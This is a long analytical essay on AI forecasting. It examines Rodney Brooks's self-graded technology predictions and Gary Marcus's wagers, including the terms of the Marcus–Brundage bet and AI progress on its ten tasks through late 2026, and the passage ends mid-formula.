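Brooks had expected a conversational agent that "carries long term context" to be in general use in 2025. He marked himself too optimistic because he thought language models still lacked memory. In January 2026, he wrote that they would need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating of the model.

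This grade is harsh. By 2025 ChatGPT could save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations. Its memory is patchy, and the underlying model does not learn from the user, but the 2018 wording requires neither a perfect memory nor a particular mechanism. Brooks's 2026 comment asks for an agent that talks as though it understands human emotions and expectations, a much stricter standard than the one he set in 2018. He could reasonably have marked the entry green. The stricter grade loses him a point, but it isn't simply a sacrifice, because it also fits his general view that AI progresses more slowly than people think.

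The grade with the least support is for Brooks's prediction that the popular press would start running stories that "the era of Deep Learning is over" by 2020. In January 2020 he said this had not quite happened. Outsiders were making the argument in opinion pieces, but reporters were not. A year later he decided that it had happened. His main evidence was a story in *The Economist* headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in".

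A story about the limitations of deep learning is different from a story that its era is over. Brooks distinguished the two in his own table, which has a separate row, BY 2018, for the technical press reporting on the limits of deep learning. In his favor, he predicted only that stories that the era is over would start to appear, so one clear example would have been enough. He did not name one, and in the same comment he admitted that hype was still the main subject of AI coverage.

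He is more candid about another prediction of this kind, that the press and researchers would outgrow the Turing test no earlier than 2022. In January 2022 he thought this was about to happen, but asked in brackets whether he was guilty of confirmation bias, which is a risk for any grader who judges the mood of the press by reading it.

The fifth disputed grade is about spaceflight. In 2018 Brooks predicted "regular paying customer orbital flights" no earlier than 2027, and in July 2026 he marked this as correct. But the company Axiom flew three passengers to the International Space Station, with a former astronaut in command, once a year from 2022 to 2025. SpaceX also flew three missions that rich individuals paid for. Brooks discounts the Axiom flights because most of the passengers were astronauts sent by governments, which is "not exactly space tourism". That is true, but his prediction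 was about paying customers, not tourists, and a government that buys a seat is a paying customer. One flight a year for four years is arguably "regular", although Axiom had none in 2026.

### How much the disputed grades matter

The table compares Brooks's grades with the harshest and kindest readings that seem fair.

| Entry | Brooks's grade | Harshest fair reading | Kindest fair reading |
|---|---|---|---|
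| Driverless taxi with arbitrary stops, NET 2032 | Ambiguous | Too pessimistic | Open |
| "Next big thing" beyond deep learning, BY 2027 | Accurate | Open | Accurate |
| Conversational agent in general use, 2025 | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Accurate |
| Press says deep learning is over, BY 2020 | Accurate | Too optimistic | Accurate |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers, NET 2027 | Accurate | Too pessimistic | Accurate |
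| Accurate dates out of those decided | 29 of 34 (85%) | 26 of 33 (79%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |

His overall score does not depend much on who grades these five, but his conclusion that he was "a little too optimistic" is less secure. By his own grading, three dates were too optimistic and one was too pessimistic. On the harshest reading, four were too optimistic and three too pessimistic, and one of the four is about what newspapers would print. The evidence that a cautious forecaster still expected too much therefore rests on a handful of entries, and Brooks had some freedom in grading several of them.

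### What he changed and what he left alone

Brooks has always said that he would not edit his original post, and as of January 2020 he had still not corrected its typos. Each year he copied the tables into a new post and added dated comments in a separate column. This lets readers check his grades against the original wording.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he had changed none of the text in the first three columns since 2018, but at least one date has changed. His 2020 and 2021 scorecards gave the first driverless taxi service in a major US city as NET ("no earlier than") 2022, while those since January 2022 give it as NET 2021. The earlier year makes the prediction slightly safer. The change looks like a copying error. It did not affect the grade, because by his account no such service existed before the end of 2021.

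That grade also depends on excluding Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo opened a service to the public in October 2020 with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks objected to counting it because remote staff oversaw the cars and because most Americans would not call Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, a major city. If he applied his 2026 concession on remote operators here, only the objection about Chandler's size would support the grade. That objection is fair, though Brooks himself noted that Chandler was the 84th-largest city in the country, which puts it among the 100 biggest cities covered by his other taxi prediction.

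In January 2024 Brooks removed the old comments from his tables because the column had grown too long, and he has since referred readers to the 2023 scorecard for them. The removed comments include his explanation of the press grade and his 2022 remark that every candidate for the next big thing came out of deep learning. The latest table therefore shows a green mark without the doubts that preceded it.

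The most important change to the grading came in January 2025, when Brooks added what he calls "hemming and hawing". He uses it when something seems to have happened much sooner than he predicted, but what companies delivered is not what people expected in 2018. Waymo's taxis are his main example, and flying cars are another. He predicted that Americans with enough money would not be able to buy a flying car before 2036. In October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* writer who had trained for seven days to fly a one-seat electric aircraft priced at $190,000 announced that flying cars were here. Brooks does not accept the aircraft as a car because it cannot drive on a road.

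Brooks argues that he kept his definitions while the companies changed theirs. In 2018 they were promising cars that needed no human help and aircraft that could also drive on the highway. They later offered something easier under the same names, and he sees no reason to lose points for that. This is a good defense where he wrote down the stricter meaning in advance, as he did for taxis by January 2019 and for flying cars by January 2021. The ordinary meaning of "car" also supports him on flying cars, since people expect a car to be able to use a road.

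The defense does not help with language models, where Brooks accepted something that his own wording seems to exclude. His definition of the new category is also one-sided, whether or not he intended that. It applies only when an event appears to have come early, so it can change a red mark to an ambiguous one when he is accused of underestimating technology, but not when he was too optimistic.

Other changes have gone against him. He recolored his correct prediction about driverless freeway lanes as too optimistic, and asked whether he deserved credit for it, or for his prediction about self-parking garages, when nobody had been working on either. He has also held himself to the rule that unexpected events are no excuse. His prediction of more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026 failed after Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon.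 Brooks attributed the pause to a change of plan at NASA, which he could hardly have foreseen, but still wrote that he had been too optimistic.

### Seven early verdicts and the end of the tables

In his July 2026 post, Brooks graded seven predictions before their deadlines. He marked the four due in six months with one asterisk and the three due in eighteen months with two. He had also done this in January 2019, after SpaceX moved its target for a private trip around the Moon to 2023, when he graded his own prediction of "no earlier than 2020" a year ahead of time.

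An event before the predicted date can prove a NET prediction wrong or a BY prediction right, but the opposite verdicts remain uncertain until that date has passed. In July, Brooks marked six NET dates as correct and the BY date for tourist flights as missed, so all seven verdicts were uncertain in this way. He was using new forecasts to grade his old ones. None of the new forecasts is reckless, but he could have learned the actual outcomes by waiting at most eighteen months.

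The early verdicts let him retire the long tables. Nineteen dates are still open. Five are labeled "not in my lifetime", and the rest fall in 2030 or later. He says he will mention each prediction when its date comes up and will keep writing a yearly review of the three fields. In January he planned to gather eight years of comments into one archival post, but the July post lists only the predictions and their dates, so the reasons for the grades are still scattered across the older scorecards.

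Brooks understandably dropped the tables, which had almost nothing left to report. But for the next three years he will have no dated predictions from 2018 to settle in his annual review, and its value as a test will depend on what he has replaced the tables with.

### The five predictions for the decade to 2036

In January 2025 Brooks said he would make a new set of predictions for 2026 to 2036, with "real meat" for readers to check. He posted five on social media on 26 March and repeated them on his blog three weeks later in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025). The predictions give no dates within the decade, no probabilities and no numerical thresholds.

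| Subject | What he predicts | What would count against him | What is left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will simulate physical systems directly instead of running general computations | A general-purpose quantum computer that is useful outside physics and materials | What counts as successful |
| Self-driving cars | Waymo and Zoox will determine whether the technology succeeds in the US, and "no one else matters" | A third company, such as Tesla, running a large driverless service | How large a rival must be to matter |
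| Humanoid robots | The dexterity of robots in use will stay "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people without new mechanical systems | Robots in ordinary use that handle objects about as well as people do | What is pathetic, and what is a new mechanical system |
| Neural computation | Researchers will try replacements for today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner will emerge by 2036 | One replacement taking over, or no serious attempts | What is a clear winner |
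| Language models | Models that can explain which data led to an output will be key to good deployments, and much added machinery will keep models under control | Widespread, trusted use of models that cannot trace their outputs to data | What is "key", and which deployments are good |

The prediction about self-driving cars has the clearest test. Brooks names two companies, Waymo and Zoox, and anyone will be able to see whether a third has grown to their size. He does not say whether the two will succeed, so his prediction would hold whether they spread across the United States or both fail and the industry collapses. He adds that the key measure will be how often humans have to intervene, a figure the companies do not advertise.

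Brooks's prediction about humanoids contradicts the industry's boldest claims. One chief executive has forecast humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, and if that happened with machines that could do the housework, Brooks would clearly be wrong. A more modest success would be harder to grade, because he wrote in January 2026 that dexterity could improve markedly over the decade and still be pathetic. He also expects companies to put wheels and simple grippers on their robots and keep calling them humanoids. To avoid a dispute over the name, he has said in advance that such a machine would not be what companies are promising today. He made no such clarification about taxis until a year after his original prediction.

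The new prediction also narrows his old window of 2030 to 2040 for dexterous robot hands, in which he had added "I hope!" to the later date. If hands are still pathetic beyond 2036, dexterous ones would have at most about four years to reach the market by 2040.

For neural computation, the grade will depend on how strictly Brooks reads his own wording. A new kind of artificial neuron that replaced the current one would prove him wrong. But researchers may well combine new units with old ones, and he would then face the same question he faced over "beyond deep learning", which he has answered both ways.

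Brooks's prediction about language models is the weakest test. Half of it was nearly true from the start, because companies were already surrounding their models with controls when he made it. The other half, about models that can explain which data led to their outputs, could fail. But in his first review, in January 2026, Brooks cited the links that Google's Gemini attaches to its answers as a step in this direction. A link gives the reader a page to check but doesn't identify the training data that produced the answer. If links count, this half is also nearly true already.

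## Gary Marcus's wagers and the terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet

Unlike Rodney Brooks, who grades his own predictions, Gary Marcus has looked for people to bet against. In May 2022 Elon Musk said on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then.

Marcus defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's or better. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said he was happy with that. But the definition could not settle a bet, so Marcus added five tasks, adapted from something he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just written at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

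- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what they want;
- read a novel and reliably answer the same kind of question, including about things the text only implies;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- reliably write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing code;
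- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and translate them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI did at least three of the five tasks. Marcus reasoned that one or two successes would not show that a system was general. In June 2024 he added a note, labeled as a clarification, that a single system had to do all three.

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts soon brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on the foundation's website. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. The argument is weak because, as they noted, half a million dollars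 is "chump change" to Musk, so he had almost nothing to gain from a bet that might embarrass him.

In an article for Duke CE, an executive-education company, Wadhwa described Marcus's offer as an even-money bet. If Marcus meant the offer seriously, he thought it more likely than not that AI would fail at three or more of the five tasks through 2029.

### The million-dollar offers

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus answered with an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. On X, he had offered Musk a $1 million bet, and moments later the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise it to $10 million. Musk did not answer these offers either, and his staff did not reply when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

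This was a much safer bet for a skeptic than the first one. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so Marcus would have won with a single counterexample. Under the 2022 terms, he would have lost if AI had managed three of five tasks. He wrote a few days later that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place.

In the same post, Marcus listed eleven things that ordinary people do and three that only the most skilled people do, and doubted that AI could do them by the end of 2025. The ordinary tasks included driving in an unfamiliar place, riding a mountain bike through a forest, cleaning a stranger's house and babysitting. Seven of the fourteen involve physical action, which is odd in a reply to a claim about intellectual work. He acknowledged that AI might manage some of them in time.

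After Musk's date passed, Taylor graded his claim "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, but said the uneven abilities of AI systems made it hard to judge. On 31 August 2026, Musk made a new claim that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complained that Musk had quietly postponed the date by two years. Marcus had offered another $1 million and again received no reply.

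None of these offers cost Marcus anything, and he didn't expect the 2024 one to. A reader had set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept it, and Marcus counted himself among the 93% who thought Musk would not. If the chance of acceptance is 7%, someone certain to lose a $1 million bet would lose only $70,000 on average by offering it, and would get publicity whether or not it was accepted. An unanswered challenge is therefore much weaker evidence of belief than an accepted bet.

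Others have accepted smaller wagers from Marcus. He made one in October 2022 with Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist known for his work on automated mathematical reasoning, and Szegedy raised it again in October 2026. The exact claim, deadline and stake could not be established, so the bet cannot be counted for either side. Another, with the forecaster Nathan Young, is about the progress of Waymo's robotaxis relative to Tesla's. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) attracted only eight forecasters, who gave Marcus a 66% chance of winning. The question closes at the end of December 2026.

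### The bet of 30 December 2024

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. In December, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI exceeding human performance in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to be built and deployed in the next few years. He admitted that he had no airtight argument for this. But it was a strong claim from someone who knew the industry, and unlike Musk, he was willing to bet on it.

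Marcus and Brundage published their terms on 30 December in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

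Marcus and Brundage drew the tasks from two earlier lists by Marcus. They described four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expertise, and four as testing the limits of the most skilled humans. The table lists the tasks in that order.

| | What AI must do | Level | In the 2022 list | In the April 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and how they change | Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes |
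| 2 | Read new mainstream novels without reading reviews and reliably answer similar questions, including about what the text implies | Ordinary adult | Yes | No |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | No | Yes |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No | Yes |
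| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No | Yes |
| 6 | Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Expert | Yes | No |
| 7 | Write fiction and non-fiction books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient humans | No | Yes |
| 8 | Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient humans | No | Yes |
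| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient humans | No | Yes |
| 10 | Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient humans | Yes | No |

Marcus and Brundage left out everything that involves physical action because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This removed the cooking task from the 2022 list and the seven physical items from the 2024 list.

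They also limited how specialized the systems can be. Ten separate systems would not count, and neither would a system built entirely for a single task. They allowed some tailoring, on the grounds that a person who had never seen a film could not write a great screenplay either. The terms set no exact cutoff between one system and ten, so if four systems managed two tasks each, the judges would have to decide whether that was general enough.

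Marcus is likely to press this point. After OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system behind them might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software and synthetic training data, with no generality at all. He objected that OpenAI had published too little about its methods for anyone to tell. The judges may have the same problem, because the companies with the strongest systems don't have to explain how those systems work.

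### What the judges have to decide

The judges will decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, which the terms define as roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it. For example, a company might see no profit in a system that masters new video games, but Brundage would still get the point if the judges thought someone could have built one within those limits.

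This rule is sensible and favors Brundage, but it requires the judges to rule on things that have not happened. That may be manageable for obituaries, but it is much harder for a Nobel-caliber discovery, since the only convincing evidence that AI could make one is that it has. The budget can also work against Brundage, because if a laboratory spent far more than $1 million of computing on one discovery, Marcus could argue that it falls outside the limit. The judges would have some leeway, since the word "say" appears before the figures.

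The alternative is to run proper tests, but somebody would have to pay for them, and the terms do not provide for this. Using the full allowance on all ten tasks would take 100 person-weeks and $10 million of computing, about 450 times the combined stakes of $22,000. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide, but they will probably rely mostly on what companies and researchers have published by then.

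Marcus and Brundage worded most of the tasks loosely, as commenters on their post quickly noticed. One pointed out that the terms hardly mention repeatability, so a single legal brief without an invented case might be a fluke. Another noted that 10,000 lines of code can be a compiler or a simple website, and that some programming languages pack far more logic into a line than others. For the books and screenplays, "Pulitzer-caliber" doesn't specify a procedure for judging, and Pulitzer juries reject many excellent books every year. A third commenter suggested a test in which judges read unfamiliar works, some by AI and some by prize-winning humans, and try to tell them apart.

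The remedy for these problems is to give the judges broad discretion. When a commenter asked about films that viewers disagree over, one of the bettors, apparently Marcus, began his reply with "If I were a judge (and I am not)". He said he would accept an answer that called the question hard and set out the considerations on each side, since nobody expected machines to be magic.

Nobody else has been named to the panel or ruled out. The terms require a panel chosen "by mutual agreement" but specify no size, no voting rule and no procedure if the two men cannot agree on members. With a year left, this is the most serious gap in the bet. Two reasonable panels could differ by several tasks on the same evidence, depending on how they read words like "engaging" and "reliably". Marcus and Brundage would do better to choose the panel before the evidence is complete, while neither can be sure which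 judges would favor him.

### The two amendments

Marcus and Brundage have since clarified two of the tasks. Biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of obituaries in *The New York Times*. This replaces a vague standard ("engaging") with one a judge can look up, but also makes the task harder. Most adults could not write a *Times* obituary, so the task no longer really belongs among the four easiest.

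The amendment on mathematics is more complicated. A computer can check a proof only if every step, and every earlier theorem the proof uses, is written in a formal language. Libraries of formalized theorems cover only part of mathematics. A three-page proof may cite a result whose own proof takes hundreds of pages and relies on further results outside the libraries. Because the original task allowed "arbitrary" proofs, it could have required an AI to formalize large areas of mathematics before it reached the proof in question.

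The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about this and discussed them with Davis, who had originally framed the task. Under the amended terms, the papers may use only definitions and theorems that are in existing formal libraries or that can be traced back to those libraries in at most *N* additional pages of reading. The bettors list *N* as "TBA". The judges would test an AI on twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, and it would have to succeed on all of them.

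The amendment makes each proof easier but requires the system to get all twenty right. A system that succeeds on 95% of suitable papers would have a 36% chance of doing that (0.95²⁰). For an even chance, it would need to succeed on about 96.6%. The choice of papers also matters, because published proofs sometimes contain mistakes, and a wrong proof cannot be translated faithfully into one that passes the check. The judges have the final say on this task too, and could presumably replace a faulty paper. This task is now the only one of the ten with a numerical pass mark for repeated success.

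### What the odds reveal about each side

Marcus risks $2,000 to gain $20,000, so the bet breaks even if AI has a 90.9% chance (20,000/22,000) of managing eight tasks. Brundage should accept only if he thinks the chance is at least that high, while Marcus could accept even if he thought Brundage was 90% likely to win.

By agreeing to these terms, Brundage expressed a strong view and Marcus expressed almost none. The two men added a note advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. His even-money offer to Musk in 2022 was more revealing in principle, although Musk never took it. So was his separate prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved by then. Taylor graded the prediction as correct. While the question was still open, the *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*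 page on the prediction market Manifold showed a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four that year, so the market also favored Marcus's side.

Marcus and Brundage have each pledged to donate their own stake whoever wins, and the winner will choose where all the money goes. Charities will receive $22,000 in total, including $20,000 from Brundage.

How much this matters depends on what the bettors think of each other's charities. Suppose both would have given the money away without a bet, and each values a dollar to the other's charity at a fraction *f* of a dollar to his own. Then Brundage loses $20,000 × (1 − *f*) if he is wrong and gains $2,000 × (1 − *f*) if he is right. A higher *f* shrinks both amounts but leaves the ratio at ten to one, so the break-even probability does not change. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity is 80% as good as his own, he is effectively risking $4,000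 to gain $400.

That gives publicity more weight. If it is worth *B* to Brundage whoever wins, he should accept when the probability of eight tasks is above

(*L* − *B*) / (*G* + *L*),

where *L* is what he can lose and *G* what he can gain. Suppose *B* is $1,000. If he cares nothing for Marcus's charity, the minimum is 19,000/22,000, or 86%. If he values it at 80% of his own, the minimum falls to 3,000/4,400, or 68%. For Marcus the effect is even larger. Attention worth $2,000 would justify the bet for him even if he were certain to lose.

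Brundage probably does not need this excuse. He had already called superhuman AI almost certain before any money was involved, and a reputation for sound forecasts matters more to a policy researcher than having to donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. But the bet is more specific than his essay, which said "the next few years". In a 2025 forecast that Taylor quotes, he expected "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. An AI could fit that description and still fail three of the ten tasks, which would lose him the bet.

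### Why Brundage needs two of the hardest tasks

Six of the ten tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts. The other four are writing prize-worthy books, writing prize-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries and translating proofs. Brundage needs eight to win, so even if AI manages all six easier tasks, it must also complete two of the harder four, plus another for each easier task it fails. Marcus wins if any three tasks are unmet, so he would win even if AI matched good lawyers and programmers and translated the proofs, as long as it failed at the books, screenplays and discoveries.

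It takes a lot of confidence to accept ten-to-one odds on these terms. Assume that AI is certain to manage the easier six, and that the other four are independent and equally likely. If *q* is the chance of success on each, the chance of at least two successes is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³.

This reaches 90.9% when *q* is about 69%, so Brundage would need to give AI a 69% chance of writing Pulitzer-caliber books within three years, and the same chance of completing each of the other three tasks. If all ten tasks were equally uncertain, he would need to give each about an 89% chance.

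The tasks are not really independent. A system that could write a prize-worthy novel could probably write a good screenplay, and a surge in AI abilities would help with every task. If the four hardest tasks would either all succeed or all fail, Brundage would need a 90.9% chance of success on the group. He might also have been much surer of the proofs than of the books. If the proofs were certain, he would need only one success from the other three tasks, but that would still require about a 55% chance on each if they were independent.

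Commenters quickly noticed that the terms favored Marcus. One expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027 but told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, since hardly any humans can do tasks 7, 8 or 9. Another wanted to join Marcus's side of the bet and offered to let Brundage's side win with seven tasks, or even six.

In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%, based on 54 forecasters. If the forecast was right, Brundage had a 17% chance of gaining $2,000 and an 83% chance of losing $20,000, for an expected loss of $16,260. However, the forecast is now nearly two years old and dates from within weeks of the signing.

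### Did the bar move?

Marcus's three standards differ in more than their lists of tasks.

| | 2022 challenge to Musk | April 2024 offer to Musk | Marcus–Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| What AI must do | Three of five tasks | Any intellectual work that any human can do | Eight of ten tasks |
| Physical tasks | One | None in the claim, seven among Marcus's examples | None |
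| Number of systems | One, by a clarification of June 2024 | Not stated | Not ten separate ones; some tailoring allowed |
| Money | $500,000 at even odds | $1 million, then $10 million | $2,000 against $20,000 |
| Status | Never accepted | Never accepted | Open |

The bet with Brundage set a higher bar for AI than Marcus's 2022 rules did. A system that could explain films, answer questions about novels and write large programs without bugs would have beaten Marcus under the 2022 rules. Under the bet, it would score three of the eight points it needs. Even a system that could do every non-physical task on the 2022 list would score only four, and the new deadline is two years earlier. When Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, they gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of the 2022 tasks before 2030.

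Other changes made the bet easier for AI. Marcus dropped the cook task, which may well be the hardest of the 2022 tasks for AI, and he no longer requires a single system to do the tasks. The amendment on proofs also removed an unreasonable demand. These concessions are small compared with the addition of three tasks that almost no human can do and the threshold of eight tasks.

Raising the standard was not goalpost shifting in the usual sense. In 2022 Marcus was answering a claim about human-level AI, while the 2024 list was a response to Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any one person. Brundage had made a claim much closer to Musk's, and he accepted the list in writing, before the result was known, at odds that favored Marcus. AI also had not met the 2022 standard when Marcus adopted the new one.

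There is still some tension in how Marcus uses the word "general". In 2022 he was prepared to lose a bet on AGI if one system did three fairly ordinary things. By the end of 2024 he was asking for eight of ten tasks, including two at the limit of human ability, as strong evidence of the same property. He offered the first standard as the line that would decide the bet, so people will probably remind him of it if AI meets that standard but completes fewer than eight of the later tasks. He could reply that the first standard was a minimum and the second a proof.

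Less than two months after the bet, Daniel Reeves wrote in *Bulls vs Bears*, a post in his newsletter AGI Friday, that he wished Marcus would "commit to a line in the sand" beyond which he would admit to being wrong. Marcus had already done so by making the bet, but Reeves's complaint still has some force because the line is so high. Marcus wins even if AI manages seven of the tasks by the end of 2027, and the terms don't require him to concede that such a result would go a long way toward refuting him.

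## How far AI has met the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks by December 2026

On 2 September 2026, in a post about Elon Musk's forecasts, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not go through the tasks one by one, and mentioned only that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Brundage does not seem to have published his own count in 2026.

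The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had a very different impression of the same months. On 15 September he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that AI's advances had reached a crescendo that "one needs to be a particular kind of idiot to deny". He was not scoring the bet. In the two weeks between Marcus's count and Aaronson's post, Anthropic had announced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Marcus had therefore made his count just before the best evidence on two of the ten tasks began to appear.

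For most of the other eight tasks, the evidence is thin, and neither man appears to have run a trial on the bet's terms. The bet is about whether AI can do each task, so its terms don't allow a judge to score a task as a failure just because nobody has tried it, but scoring it as a success would be a guess.

### Films and novels

Marcus and Brundage require that the works be new to the model. Otherwise, it could repeat what critics and fans have written about a famous plot. A fair test would therefore use a film or novel released after the model's training data ends, give the model no internet access, and ask about things the work implies but never states.

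In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, a deadline two years later than the bet's. AI systems can certainly handle a novel's length, since they now work through mathematical arguments of several hundred pages. But following a character's motives is a different skill, and AI abilities are uneven enough that success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

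The verdict on the novel task depends on what "reliably" means. A system that answers 100 questions about several new novels without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A strict panel might want several hundred questions, and it would have to decide what counts as a mistake when careful readers disagree. Ordinary people also misremember plots, so a fair panel would give human readers the same questions and compare the results.

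The film task is harder to judge. The summary must not include anything that didn't happen, so one invented scene, the kind of error Marcus complains about, would fail it. The system must also "know when to laugh", and there is no set of correct answers to check this against. Judges could record where a cinema audience laughs and ask the system to mark the same moments, but the terms set no threshold for how closely the two must match.

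A lenient judge would probably count both tasks as met because neither looks out of reach for a well-funded team, but a strict judge would wait until an AI system had been tested on them.

### Obituaries and legal briefs

The amendment that ties obituaries to the standard of *The New York Times* matters because much of a *Times* obituary comes from reporters' calls to relatives and colleagues. A system that can use only published sources lacks that material, however well it writes. A lenient judge would give the system a reporter's notes and assess the writing, while a strict one would ask it to produce the whole article.

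The wording is more lenient on accuracy. It prohibits "obvious" hallucinations that reliable sources do not support, so a wrong middle name might be allowed, but an invented marriage would not. A team could also build a second system, within the bet's budget, to check each sentence against the sources.

Legal briefs have a stricter rule, because they must not cite any invented cases. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and other courts have dealt with similar filings since. These incidents show what happens when lawyers file a chatbot's output without checking it, but they don't measure how often AI invents cases, because nobody counts the briefs that contain no invented ones. The people involved also spent far less than $1 million on the problem. It is easy to look up whether a case exists, so a system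 connected to a legal database could remove the false ones before anyone saw the brief.

Even a system with a very low error rate could fail a demanding test. If the test covered twenty briefs with thirty citations each, a system that invents one case in a thousand would have a 45% chance of inventing at least one among the 600 citations (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰). The database check would have to be close to perfect.

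A brief can also cite a real case for something the court never held. This would make the brief less "cogent" even though the case isn't invented, and opposing lawyers would notice. Retired judges could easily test persuasiveness by rating AI and human briefs without knowing which is which. Until someone runs that test, both tasks have the same status as the film and novel tasks.

### New video games

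The best evidence on video games is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve all of the games and that the leading models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's confirmation of the 100% score. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. The bet allows some tailoring, so Astra's 100% is relevant.

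This comes close to the second half of the task, solving original puzzles in an unfamiliar game. The first half requires learning the basics of "almost any" new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3's games are simple and give the player time to think. A new commercial game may require quick reactions in a three-dimensional world, and a model that reasons for thirty seconds before each move would lose before it learned the controls.

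A lenient judge would count the task as met because AI has shown it can learn strange rules from scratch, which is presumably what Marcus cared about. A strict judge would have the system play twenty games released the following month.

### Large programs from plain descriptions

Forecasters have most often underestimated AI in software. An employee of the AI testing organization METR published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks, the software engineering forecasts felt "much too conservative", according to the Planned Obsolescence post *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and its headline figure for a model is the length of task the model completes about half the time. That figure is good for tracking progress, but a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable in the sense the bet requires.

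*hurtling through 2026* revisits a forecast closer to the task, about games made from a single paragraph of instructions, and grades it with help from two AI models, Sol and Fable. The models thought that AI had probably met the easier version, and pointed to visual novels on Steam whose makers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of those games took much more human effort than writing a paragraph, but thought that a good general-purpose agent could probably make one from a paragraph alone. Both models agreed that AI had clearly not met the harder version, which asked for ten hours of play as good as an admired text adventure, or a visual novel decidedly better than a well-known one.

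These are judgments about whether a game is any good. The bet asks for something else, code that is "bug-free", and few professional programmers could promise that at 10,000 lines. If a system leaves an average of *m* bugs in a program of that length, and the bugs occur independently, the chance of none is

*e*^(−*m*).

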